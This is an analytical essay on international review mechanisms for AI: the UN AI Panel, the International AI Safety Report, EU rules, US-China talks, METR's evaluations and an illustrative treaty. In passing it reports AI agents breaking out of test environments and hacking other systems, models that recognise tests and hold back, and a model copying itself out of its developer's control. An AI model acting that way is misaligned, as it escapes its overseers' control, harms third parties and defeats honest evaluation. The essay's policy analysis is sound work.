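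António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed 40 names after an open call. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Guterres said the Panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

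Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they have no such control over the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Tony Oweke, who has represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes how governments argued over this when they negotiated the resolution, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

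The richer countries mostly got their way, so no government can delay a report by objecting to a sentence or a date. But governments can also more easily disown a text they had no part in.

The General Assembly could not agree on rules for how the Panel drafts reports, makes decisions and handles conflicts of interest, and it did not say who should write them. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments sets these rules. A week after the Panel's first report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not explained how members weighed evidence, chose topics or settled disagreements. The Panel calls the report a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues would rather see the competing views set out, and they are probably right, because forty people from computer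 science, law and journalism are unlikely to agree about catastrophic risk, and a minister reading the report cannot tell which findings were contested.

The Panel's ties to industry have drawn more attention. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Four people cannot control a panel of 40, and company engineers greatly helped the ozone committees. A more serious weakness is that outsiders cannot see members' interests. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

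The Panel names its donors but does not give the amounts. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and the Panel sharply criticised OpenAI in its first brief. But publishing each member's interests would take very little effort. Tucker and colleagues also propose a standing committee on conflicts and rules on when members must step aside.

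### The July report and the evidence dilemma

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In those four months, its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The IPCC's first assessment, its quickest, took most of two years.

In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The Panel gives several reasons for the delay:

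- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
- Models now get almost perfect scores on many standard tests, so the tests can no longer tell a very capable model from a better one. On one exam written to be especially hard, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.
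- Researchers have few good ways to test AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision.

The Panel's own report has the same delay, because it summarises published research. It cites a study in which AI agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. It notes that models have improved since, so the results are a minimum for what current models can do.

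The Panel also lists questions that it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, and how far AI helps private groups to make biological weapons. It found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but little evidence on whether they work. This lack of evidence is a particular problem for anyone who wants to revise the rules, because they cannot tell which ones to keep. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should have built more on laws already in operation.

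Most countries have few other sources for this information. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. It adds that even many rich countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

### Sixty-two days from disclosure to brief

A United Nations press release calls the Panel a body "designed to move with the technology". Its first real test came within weeks of the July report, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on 21 July 2026 that models it was evaluating had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had reported the breach the week before (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026)). The Panel published a thematic brief on the incident on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's statement.

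That is very fast for an international scientific body. After ozone scientists discovered the extra CFC-11, they took a year to trace much of it to eastern China. But they had to analyse new measurements, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could use what others had found. Its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* lists its sources as the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

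The Panel also saved time by publishing an "advance unedited version" that it can correct later. Before governments had agreed on the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) similarly suggested that working groups release reports twice a year and on urgent topics, first as drafts and then in final form. Governments required only the annual report but left the Panel free to issue briefs, which made the quick response possible.

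In the brief, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for reporting incidents internationally.

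Publishing quickly meant less scrutiny. Oweke notes that the Panel's briefs go through less scientific checking than its annual reports. The press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one incident, even though the Panel also cites earlier research on AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

The count of 62 days also understates the delay, because it starts when OpenAI disclosed the events, which took place between May and July. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand information from a company, so if OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet, the Panel would have had nothing to assess. The 62 days ended with a publication that described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but recommended none of them. The Panel had no body to send these options to that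 was required to respond.

### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two assessments began at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The nominating countries included China but not the United States.

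A yearly report proved too slow for the subject, so the team published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and their risks, and the second covered safeguards. The updates shortened the longest wait between publications from about a year to less than nine months.

The 2026 edition also does some horizon scanning, using forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe how AI might develop by 2030. Progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and the edition does not choose between these. It also gives both sides of the evidence dilemma more clearly than the Panel does, warning that governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work.

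The two assessments overlap a good deal. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the Panel, which cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation. To reduce duplication, the Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks from the most capable models, leaving subjects such as bias and privacy to others. Keeping both still seems sensible in case one ends, because the Safety Report relies heavily on Britain, which provides much of its staff, and the UN's governments could decide not to renew the Panel.

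### How much changes between reports

The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Length here means how long a human expert would take. This gives a rough way to work out how far AI moves between two reports:

change = 2^(months between reports ÷ months per doubling)

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold.

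| Interval | Example | Change if doubling takes 7 months | Change if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | OpenAI's disclosure to the Panel's brief | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4 months | The Panel's first meeting to its first report | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | An annual report | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | A Panel member's term | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 4 years | An ozone assessment cycle | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

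Suppose that when a report comes out, AI can do a task that takes a person one hour. A year later, it could do tasks that take a person roughly three to eight hours, and after four years, tasks that take between three working weeks and two working years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a four-year cycle, though it suits refrigerants, looks far too slow for AI.

The pace may already be faster. A chart in the Panel's report, based on METR's data, shows that the doubling time has fallen from 6.6 months to 4.6 months since October 2024. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data that it received from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,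 mostly because AI was helping with the research. If a four-month doubling time fell to two, an annual report would span a 64-fold change. That figure is only illustrative, because METR's estimate covers one company and may not apply to the length of tasks.

The calculation covers software tasks with clear goals, and is weak evidence about nursing, diplomacy or running a laboratory. It also depends on how often the AI must succeed. METR usually measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, whereas Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could "reliably" do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Those tasks are much shorter than the ones in METR's measure, but their length grew at a similar rate.

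Harm also depends on who uses an AI system, what it can access and which safeguards surround it, so an AI that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The size of the change also depends on the measure used. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into one score, has risen in a straight line since April 2024, by about 15 points a year, nearly twice its earlier rate.

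Some findings also stay current for a long time. The Panel's statement that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions could stay true for years, while its table of test scores was probably out of date within months. An assessment body could therefore update its figures every few weeks and save its experts' time for the conclusions.

### The Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days that the same resolution set up. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. Under the Arctic fisheries treaty, by comparison, scientists meet at least two months before governments do. The official web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* offers a summary in six languages but the full text only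 in English and French.

More than 3,000 people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States took part at a working level, through a White House adviser. The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This split resembles the dispute over synthetic biology in the biodiversity convention.

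The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records calls for more computing power and skills in developing countries, protection of human rights and children, and closer international cooperation. Such a summary does not bind any government, but it avoids the kind of deadlock seen at the nuclear review conferences.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object that the UN has no authority to turn the Dialogue's discussions into enforceable commitments. They argue that researchers and campaigners documented many of the harms years ago, and that another forum for discussing them adds little. This objection is mostly fair, because although a forum without powers can still matter if it informs a decision, as the climate dialogue of 2013–2015 informed the Paris negotiations, governments are not negotiating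 a worldwide AI treaty that the Dialogue could inform.

The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the Panel and the Dialogue. Under the resolution, that review will take place in the Assembly session opening in September 2027, and the Assembly "may" then decide whether the two bodies continue.

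Linking the review to a decision on renewal is sensible, because governments that value the Panel will have to prepare for the review. But the resolution does not specify what happens if governments cannot agree. It schedules no Dialogue after May 2027, while the Panel's members serve until early 2029, so they could lose their main audience halfway through their term. The co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly twice a year, however, and a United Nations transcript shows that they have begun to do so.

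### European rules that can change

Among the international bodies working on AI, the European Union comes closest to completing the cycle. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if a company uses more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The company must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This works much like tacit acceptance in shipping. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can respond by imposing the same duties.

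The trigger may be becoming less useful. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve through techniques applied after their initial training, including using more computing power to work out each answer. That computing power does not count towards a threshold based on training, so a model below the threshold may become more capable than an older one above it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is too long by the calculation above, but the yearly checks and delegated acts allow changes in between.

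Rules that are easy to change can also become weaker. In the summer of 2026 the EU finished a package that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note. The Commission had proposed the package only the previous November.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026)). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because agents from both companies had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. The report came about four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure.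 Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, which could defeat the case (The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026)).

The Council of Europe's AI convention would also have a follow-up body, a conference of the parties that could exchange information, examine national reports and consider amendments. The conference cannot meet until enough governments have ratified the convention for it to enter into force. Each party then has two years to send its first report. Amendments would take effect only after every party had accepted them, which is the slowest kind of amendment procedure, even though AI changes unusually fast.

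### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the Panel counts for 2025, and the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. An agreement between them could therefore cover most of the industry, much as an agreement among the governments of a few producers could once cover most CFCs.

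In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be very useful in an emergency, as Chernobyl showed. Its value will depend on which incidents each side must report, how soon they must report them, and whether companies have to tell their own governments first.

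The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement, and a later meeting will have nothing definite to review.

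China and the United States are building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed China's agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. Officials and researchers at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that either group had made clear commitments, and several feared that the two groups together would deepen the division.

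### The missing step

| Task | What exists for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain or permit | EU bans on some uses, companies' own limits on releasing models | No worldwide limit on any model |
| Look ahead | Forecasts in the International AI Safety Report, the OECD's expert group | Nobody has to respond |
| Assess | The UN Panel, the International AI Safety Report | No published method or itemised interests at the Panel |
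| Measure | Companies' tests, access that companies grant, the Commission's new powers | No international right to inspect |
| Review | The Global Dialogue, the Compact review, the AI Act's review clauses | The UN has no AI rules to review |
| Change the rule | EU delegated acts | Nothing outside the EU |

Measurement is weak because it depends so much on the companies' consent. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its November assessment, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. Though this may well be a good reason for secrecy, the redactions mean that governments have to take METR's word for a finding that could change how often they need to meet. A treaty body could see such evidence in confidence, as nuclear inspectors do. The US arrangement, under which companies give the government up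 to 30 days' access to a model before release, is also voluntary.

The largest gap is that governments have no way to turn the AI Panel's findings into binding rules. They can turn an ozone panel's finding into a binding adjustment. With the AI Panel's brief of September 2026, they can only discuss it in New York in May 2027, mention it in their common understandings and take those into a review that will not produce a binding rule. The review will begin in September 2027 at the earliest. By then, a year after the brief, the tasks that AI can do may have grown 3.3-fold to 8-fold.

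A single government can act much faster. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide, and lifted the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise the fact that officials made and reversed this decision at their own discretion, without any process set by law. Other countries whose companies and hospitals might have relied on those models had no say in either decision.

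The AI Panel's co-chairs have declined to recommend policies because they say doing so would politicise the evidence. That is a sound choice for scientists, and the ozone and climate panels mostly do the same. But nobody at the UN has the job of turning the AI Panel's findings into a policy proposal.

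## Designing a review mechanism for AI

Governments could connect the UN AI panel's findings to binding rules by borrowing parts of the ozone, tuna, shipping and weapons regimes. Some would work for AI, but others depend on conditions that AI lacks.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

International regimes that respond well to data have something to count, such as tonnes of CFCs or adult tuna. AI has no comparable measure of danger. The closest is the computing power used in training, which leaves out much of what makes a model capable. If a formula set limits on AI from that measure, as one does for the tuna catch, the limits would often respond to something other than danger.

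Mistakes with AI may also be harder to undo than mistakes with CFCs. A government can close a CFC factory and wait for the gas to break down. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and once a company publishes the file or a thief copies it, nobody can get every copy back. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Girish Sastry and colleagues point out that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

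Scientists caught the makers of CFC-11 because the gas drifted to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. By contrast, an AI company's test results stay inside the company unless it shares them. Outsiders can spot a large data centre from satellite images and its electricity use, but they can't tell from these what the computers are doing.

Tests are less reliable too, because some models can tell when they are being tested. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that it held back, and repeating the same kind of test will not show which.

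The leading states are also rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If they are right, neither the United States nor China will accept an AI treaty that would keep it behind the other.

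Two features make AI easier to govern. Very few companies build the most capable models, so a treaty could start with a handful of firms, much as the ozone treaty did. These companies also need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors can count chips, and sellers can withhold them. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and they will become harder to track if more companies learn to make them.

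### What an outside evaluator could see but not publish

The problem of access is clearest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR had far better access than any international body has to an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They also reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

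The estimate was still very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. One index of test scores gave 1.9, but analysing the index in other reasonable ways gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR had kept the right to disclose that the redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot check how METR weighed that evidence. This matters because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

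Redaction is sometimes less damaging. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside companies. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research is what its competitors want.

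The same episode shows how people argue over a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI-accelerated progress, and the argument was over whether the speedup had reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of an August report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that a higher true figure seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

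In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, 118 days after that date, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

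The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the estimated range of 1.1 to 2.9. A treaty with a threshold like this one would need to settle beforehand who measures, by what method, and what happens when the range of estimates includes the threshold. The company whose product is at stake should not decide. In May, METR had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey about the use of Anthropic's models.

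### A broad convention or a conditional treaty

Villalobos and Maas worry that AI could end up with two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might write one on model safety, and China might lead developing countries in another that stresses sharing the benefits. A framework convention could keep both groups in one regime by starting with vague duties on both safety and benefit-sharing and leaving the details to protocols.

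The drawback is that protocols can take effect many years after their parent convention. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention, but under unusually good conditions.

To shorten the wait, Villalobos and Maas propose that the convention should name the protocols governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and begin checking compliance at once. They would also reward members with access to markets or AI technology. The rewards seem more promising than the deadlines, because a government that misses a negotiating deadline usually loses nothing.

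Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar convention in 2024, with nine possible protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how the convention would sort AI development by risk. Only an international laboratory could carry out development above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could go above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Governments would still have to agree on what "tolerable" and "unacceptable" mean in practice, which may be as hard as agreeing on the convention itself.

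Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty that uses the amount of computing power used in training as a first filter. Any model above a set threshold would go to a government AI safety institute, which would test it with access to its internal workings. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the company pause. Most models would face only an audit, so governments that disagree about the danger could still sign. The treaty would need both the United States and China, and would ideally cover military models too.

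There is no agreed threshold. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the lowest thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, so a threshold of 10^21 would cover much weaker models.

Any fixed number also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls to a third each year. To keep catching models of the same ability, the threshold has to fall as well:

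new threshold = old threshold ÷ 3^(years)

A threshold of 10^25 operations would need to drop to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If governments left it unchanged, a company could then train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of the computing power and not face an audit. One proposal in the review has governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

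Critics object that the link between computing power and ability is an observed pattern, which may not last. Testing ability directly avoids this problem, but Britain's AI Security Institute has written that tests cannot at present certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti adds that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade a sceptical official. One example is a randomised trial of whether untrained people get further with the model than without it.

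Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before going ahead. This is normal in other dangerous industries, but they concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. A strict version of the requirement would therefore amount to a ban. The best compromise is probably to use computing power to select models for inspection, and trials with people to decide what happens next.

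### Verification and rehearsed responses

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons from five security agreements and conclude that an AI treaty will probably need strong verification. Their cases also show how a voting rule can stop a regime from adapting. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, updates its lists by consensus. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its membership to impede updates. The other members cannot expel it and have had to set up separate controls outside the group.

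An agreement between two states, like the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, avoids that kind of gridlock, but one quarrel can end it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a wider AI agreement could reserve seats or voting power for the leading countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

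Inspectors could start with customs and financial records, which Scholefield and colleagues rank as the most feasible way to check an AI agreement. Satellite and energy monitoring come next, followed by inspections. Devices built into chips to report the chips' location or use rank last, because they need more research and might require replacing hardware already in use.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. AI companies already have internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but governments, cloud providers and rival companies would learn one another's plans for the first time during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where each organisation would file what it would do in each one, at what point and with what resources. Officials could then stress-test the plans, as RAND recommends, and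 look for gaps or clashes.

Part of the argument rests on experiments with games about climate change. When players do not know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they stop paying to avoid it, even if all of them would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to pay too little. That expectation might change if each side could see what the others had committed to do.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies would resist publishing a plan, because it would limit what managers can do later and because the company would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit. The proposal therefore includes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. Without a penalty like this, most plans would probably be too vague to test.

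### Doubts about the comparisons

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands and much harder to detect. Experts also disagree about AI's dangers, whereas nobody doubted those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that a comparison can be useful without supplying a template, for instance by showing what is likely to fail, as the Baruch Plan did. This is a fair defence of the research, although negotiators cannot learn what to write from a list of likely failures.

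In a more practical reply, also covered in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI agreement could be only about as hard as checking past nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. That seems right for large training runs, but this approach would not help with a stolen model running on a few rented machines.

The comparison with climate science has critics too. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reports an objection that the IPCC built on almost two decades of international assessments, while AI has nothing similar. It also notes that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need. The speed of the UN's AI panel has since weakened the first objection, but the second still applies because the panel has no right to company data.

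The political doubts are the most serious. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe the late 1940s as a rare period when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. Those proposals still failed, but such a period may come again for AI, and for now a design is most useful as something to have ready for it.

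### An illustrative design

The design below illustrates how the parts of a review mechanism could fit together. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are only examples. A short treaty creates a council of 15 member governments, a panel of experts and a small secretariat. The states with the largest AI developers have permanent seats on the council but no veto. Most of the detail is in annexes.

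**Restrain or permit.** Development stays legal by default. A company must register any training run above a computing threshold and test the resulting model. If the model crosses a capability threshold, the company must limit access to vetted users for up to twelve months, though a simple majority of the council can lift this limit sooner. The conditional limit follows the precedent of the Arctic agreement, and the end date is meant to avoid a repeat of the whaling moratorium. Companies will probably try to train just under the computing threshold and improve the model afterwards, so the panel needs the power to demand smaller models for review.

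Twice a year the panel publishes a short list of possible future developments and reports any disagreement among its members rather than averaging their views. The council must answer each item within 60 days, and may answer "no action" if it gives reasons. Finland's parliament has a similar duty to reply. For the most serious items, governments and companies file response plans in a registry like Mengesha's. Many of these plans will probably be vague, at least until the first joint exercise exposes their gaps.

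Twenty experts carry out the assessments, serving three-year terms and reporting once a year. They must also publish a brief within 30 days of an urgent notification, half the time the UN panel took in 2026. A few members with security clearance can see company secrets. Like METR, they must state publicly when a conclusion depends on evidence they cannot publish. It will be hard to find enough people who understand the most advanced models and have no stake in the companies that make them, and governments will have to take some findings on trust.

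Companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident or a crossed threshold to their own government, which would then have 24 hours to tell the secretariat. The World Health Organization's rules already give governments 24 hours after assessing a possible international health emergency to report it. Inspectors would check chip sales and large cloud customers against the register of training runs. Any member could request an inspection, which would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it, as under the chemical weapons treaty.

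The definition of an incident is likely to be the weak point here. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so it is unclear how dangerous it is. The annex should list examples and require a report in doubtful cases. The panel should also combine several kinds of evidence, such as trials with people, records of real use and incident reports. A model's ability to recognise one kind of test would then be less likely to distort the overall assessment.

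Each capability threshold in the annex comes with a test method and a response. The temporary hold begins if any part of the estimated range reaches the threshold, while a permanent rule requires the central estimate to reach it. The looser test for the hold will cause some false alarms, each of which will delay a useful product, but it prevents months of argument over whether an estimate just below the threshold counts as reaching it.

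**Review.** The council meets every six months. At the rates described in the previous section, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about 1.8- to 2.8-fold between meetings. The panel, or any five governments, can recall the council within 21 days, and nobody can block the meeting. Every second year the council reviews the whole treaty just before it renews the budget, so that the review can inform that decision. Small delegations will struggle with this pace, and ministers may stop coming if too many recalls are false alarms.

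The council can change an annex by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the states with large AI developers, a double majority modelled on the ozone treaty's. After 90 days, the change binds every member that has not objected, a form of tacit acceptance. Annexes can set thresholds, test methods, safeguards and reporting deadlines, but cannot create taxes or ban a whole class of technology. Parliaments authorise such changes when they ratify the treaty, as the US Congress did for faster cuts in CFCs.

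The most obvious way this could fail is if the United States or China objects. If either opts out, its companies gain an advantage and other countries will want to follow. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that states trade AI products only with states that an international body has certified as meeting its standards. That would make opting out expensive for most countries, but less so for the United States and China, which make most of the products.

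### An invented case, from threshold to rule

In this invented case, an annex sets a threshold for models that help people attack water systems. A model crosses it if at least 20% of untrained volunteers can break into a simulated control system using the model, while almost nobody in a comparison group succeeds without it. In early 2031, a company tests a new model with 200 volunteers, and 44 of them (22%) succeed.

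The panel repeats the trial with another 200 people from a standing pool, and 42 succeed. Together the two trials give 86 successes out of 400, or 21.5%. The chance error is about four percentage points either way, so the true rate could be between 17.5% and 25.5%. Even with twice as many volunteers, the panel cannot be certain that the model is over the threshold, but the treaty requires only that the central estimate be above 20%.

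| Date in 2031 | Event | Days since the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The company's trial puts the model above the threshold | 0 |
| 6 March | The company tells its government | 3 |
| 7 March | The government tells the secretariat, and the hold begins | 4 |
| 6 April | The panel publishes its brief | 34 |
| 27 April | The council meets early but cannot agree on a permanent rule | 55 |
| 29 September | The council adopts new safeguards for all such models at its regular session | 210 |
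| 28 December | The period for objections ends, and the rule takes effect | 300 |

Bargaining takes longest, at 155 of the 300 days. The wait for objections takes another 90, while testing and assessment take only 34. By the time the rule takes effect, AI may be able to do tasks about 2.7 to 5.5 times as long as those it could do when the model crossed the threshold. The temporary hold matters so much because it begins on the fourth day and lasts until the permanent rule replaces it.

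Governments could shorten the bargaining by agreeing on a default. For example, the panel's draft safeguards could become the council's decision 60 days after the early meeting unless a majority voted to change them. The council would then adopt the rule on 26 June, and it would take effect on 24 September, 95 days sooner. Many governments would refuse to give experts that much influence, but they might accept it for a narrow list of safeguards that they had approved in advance.

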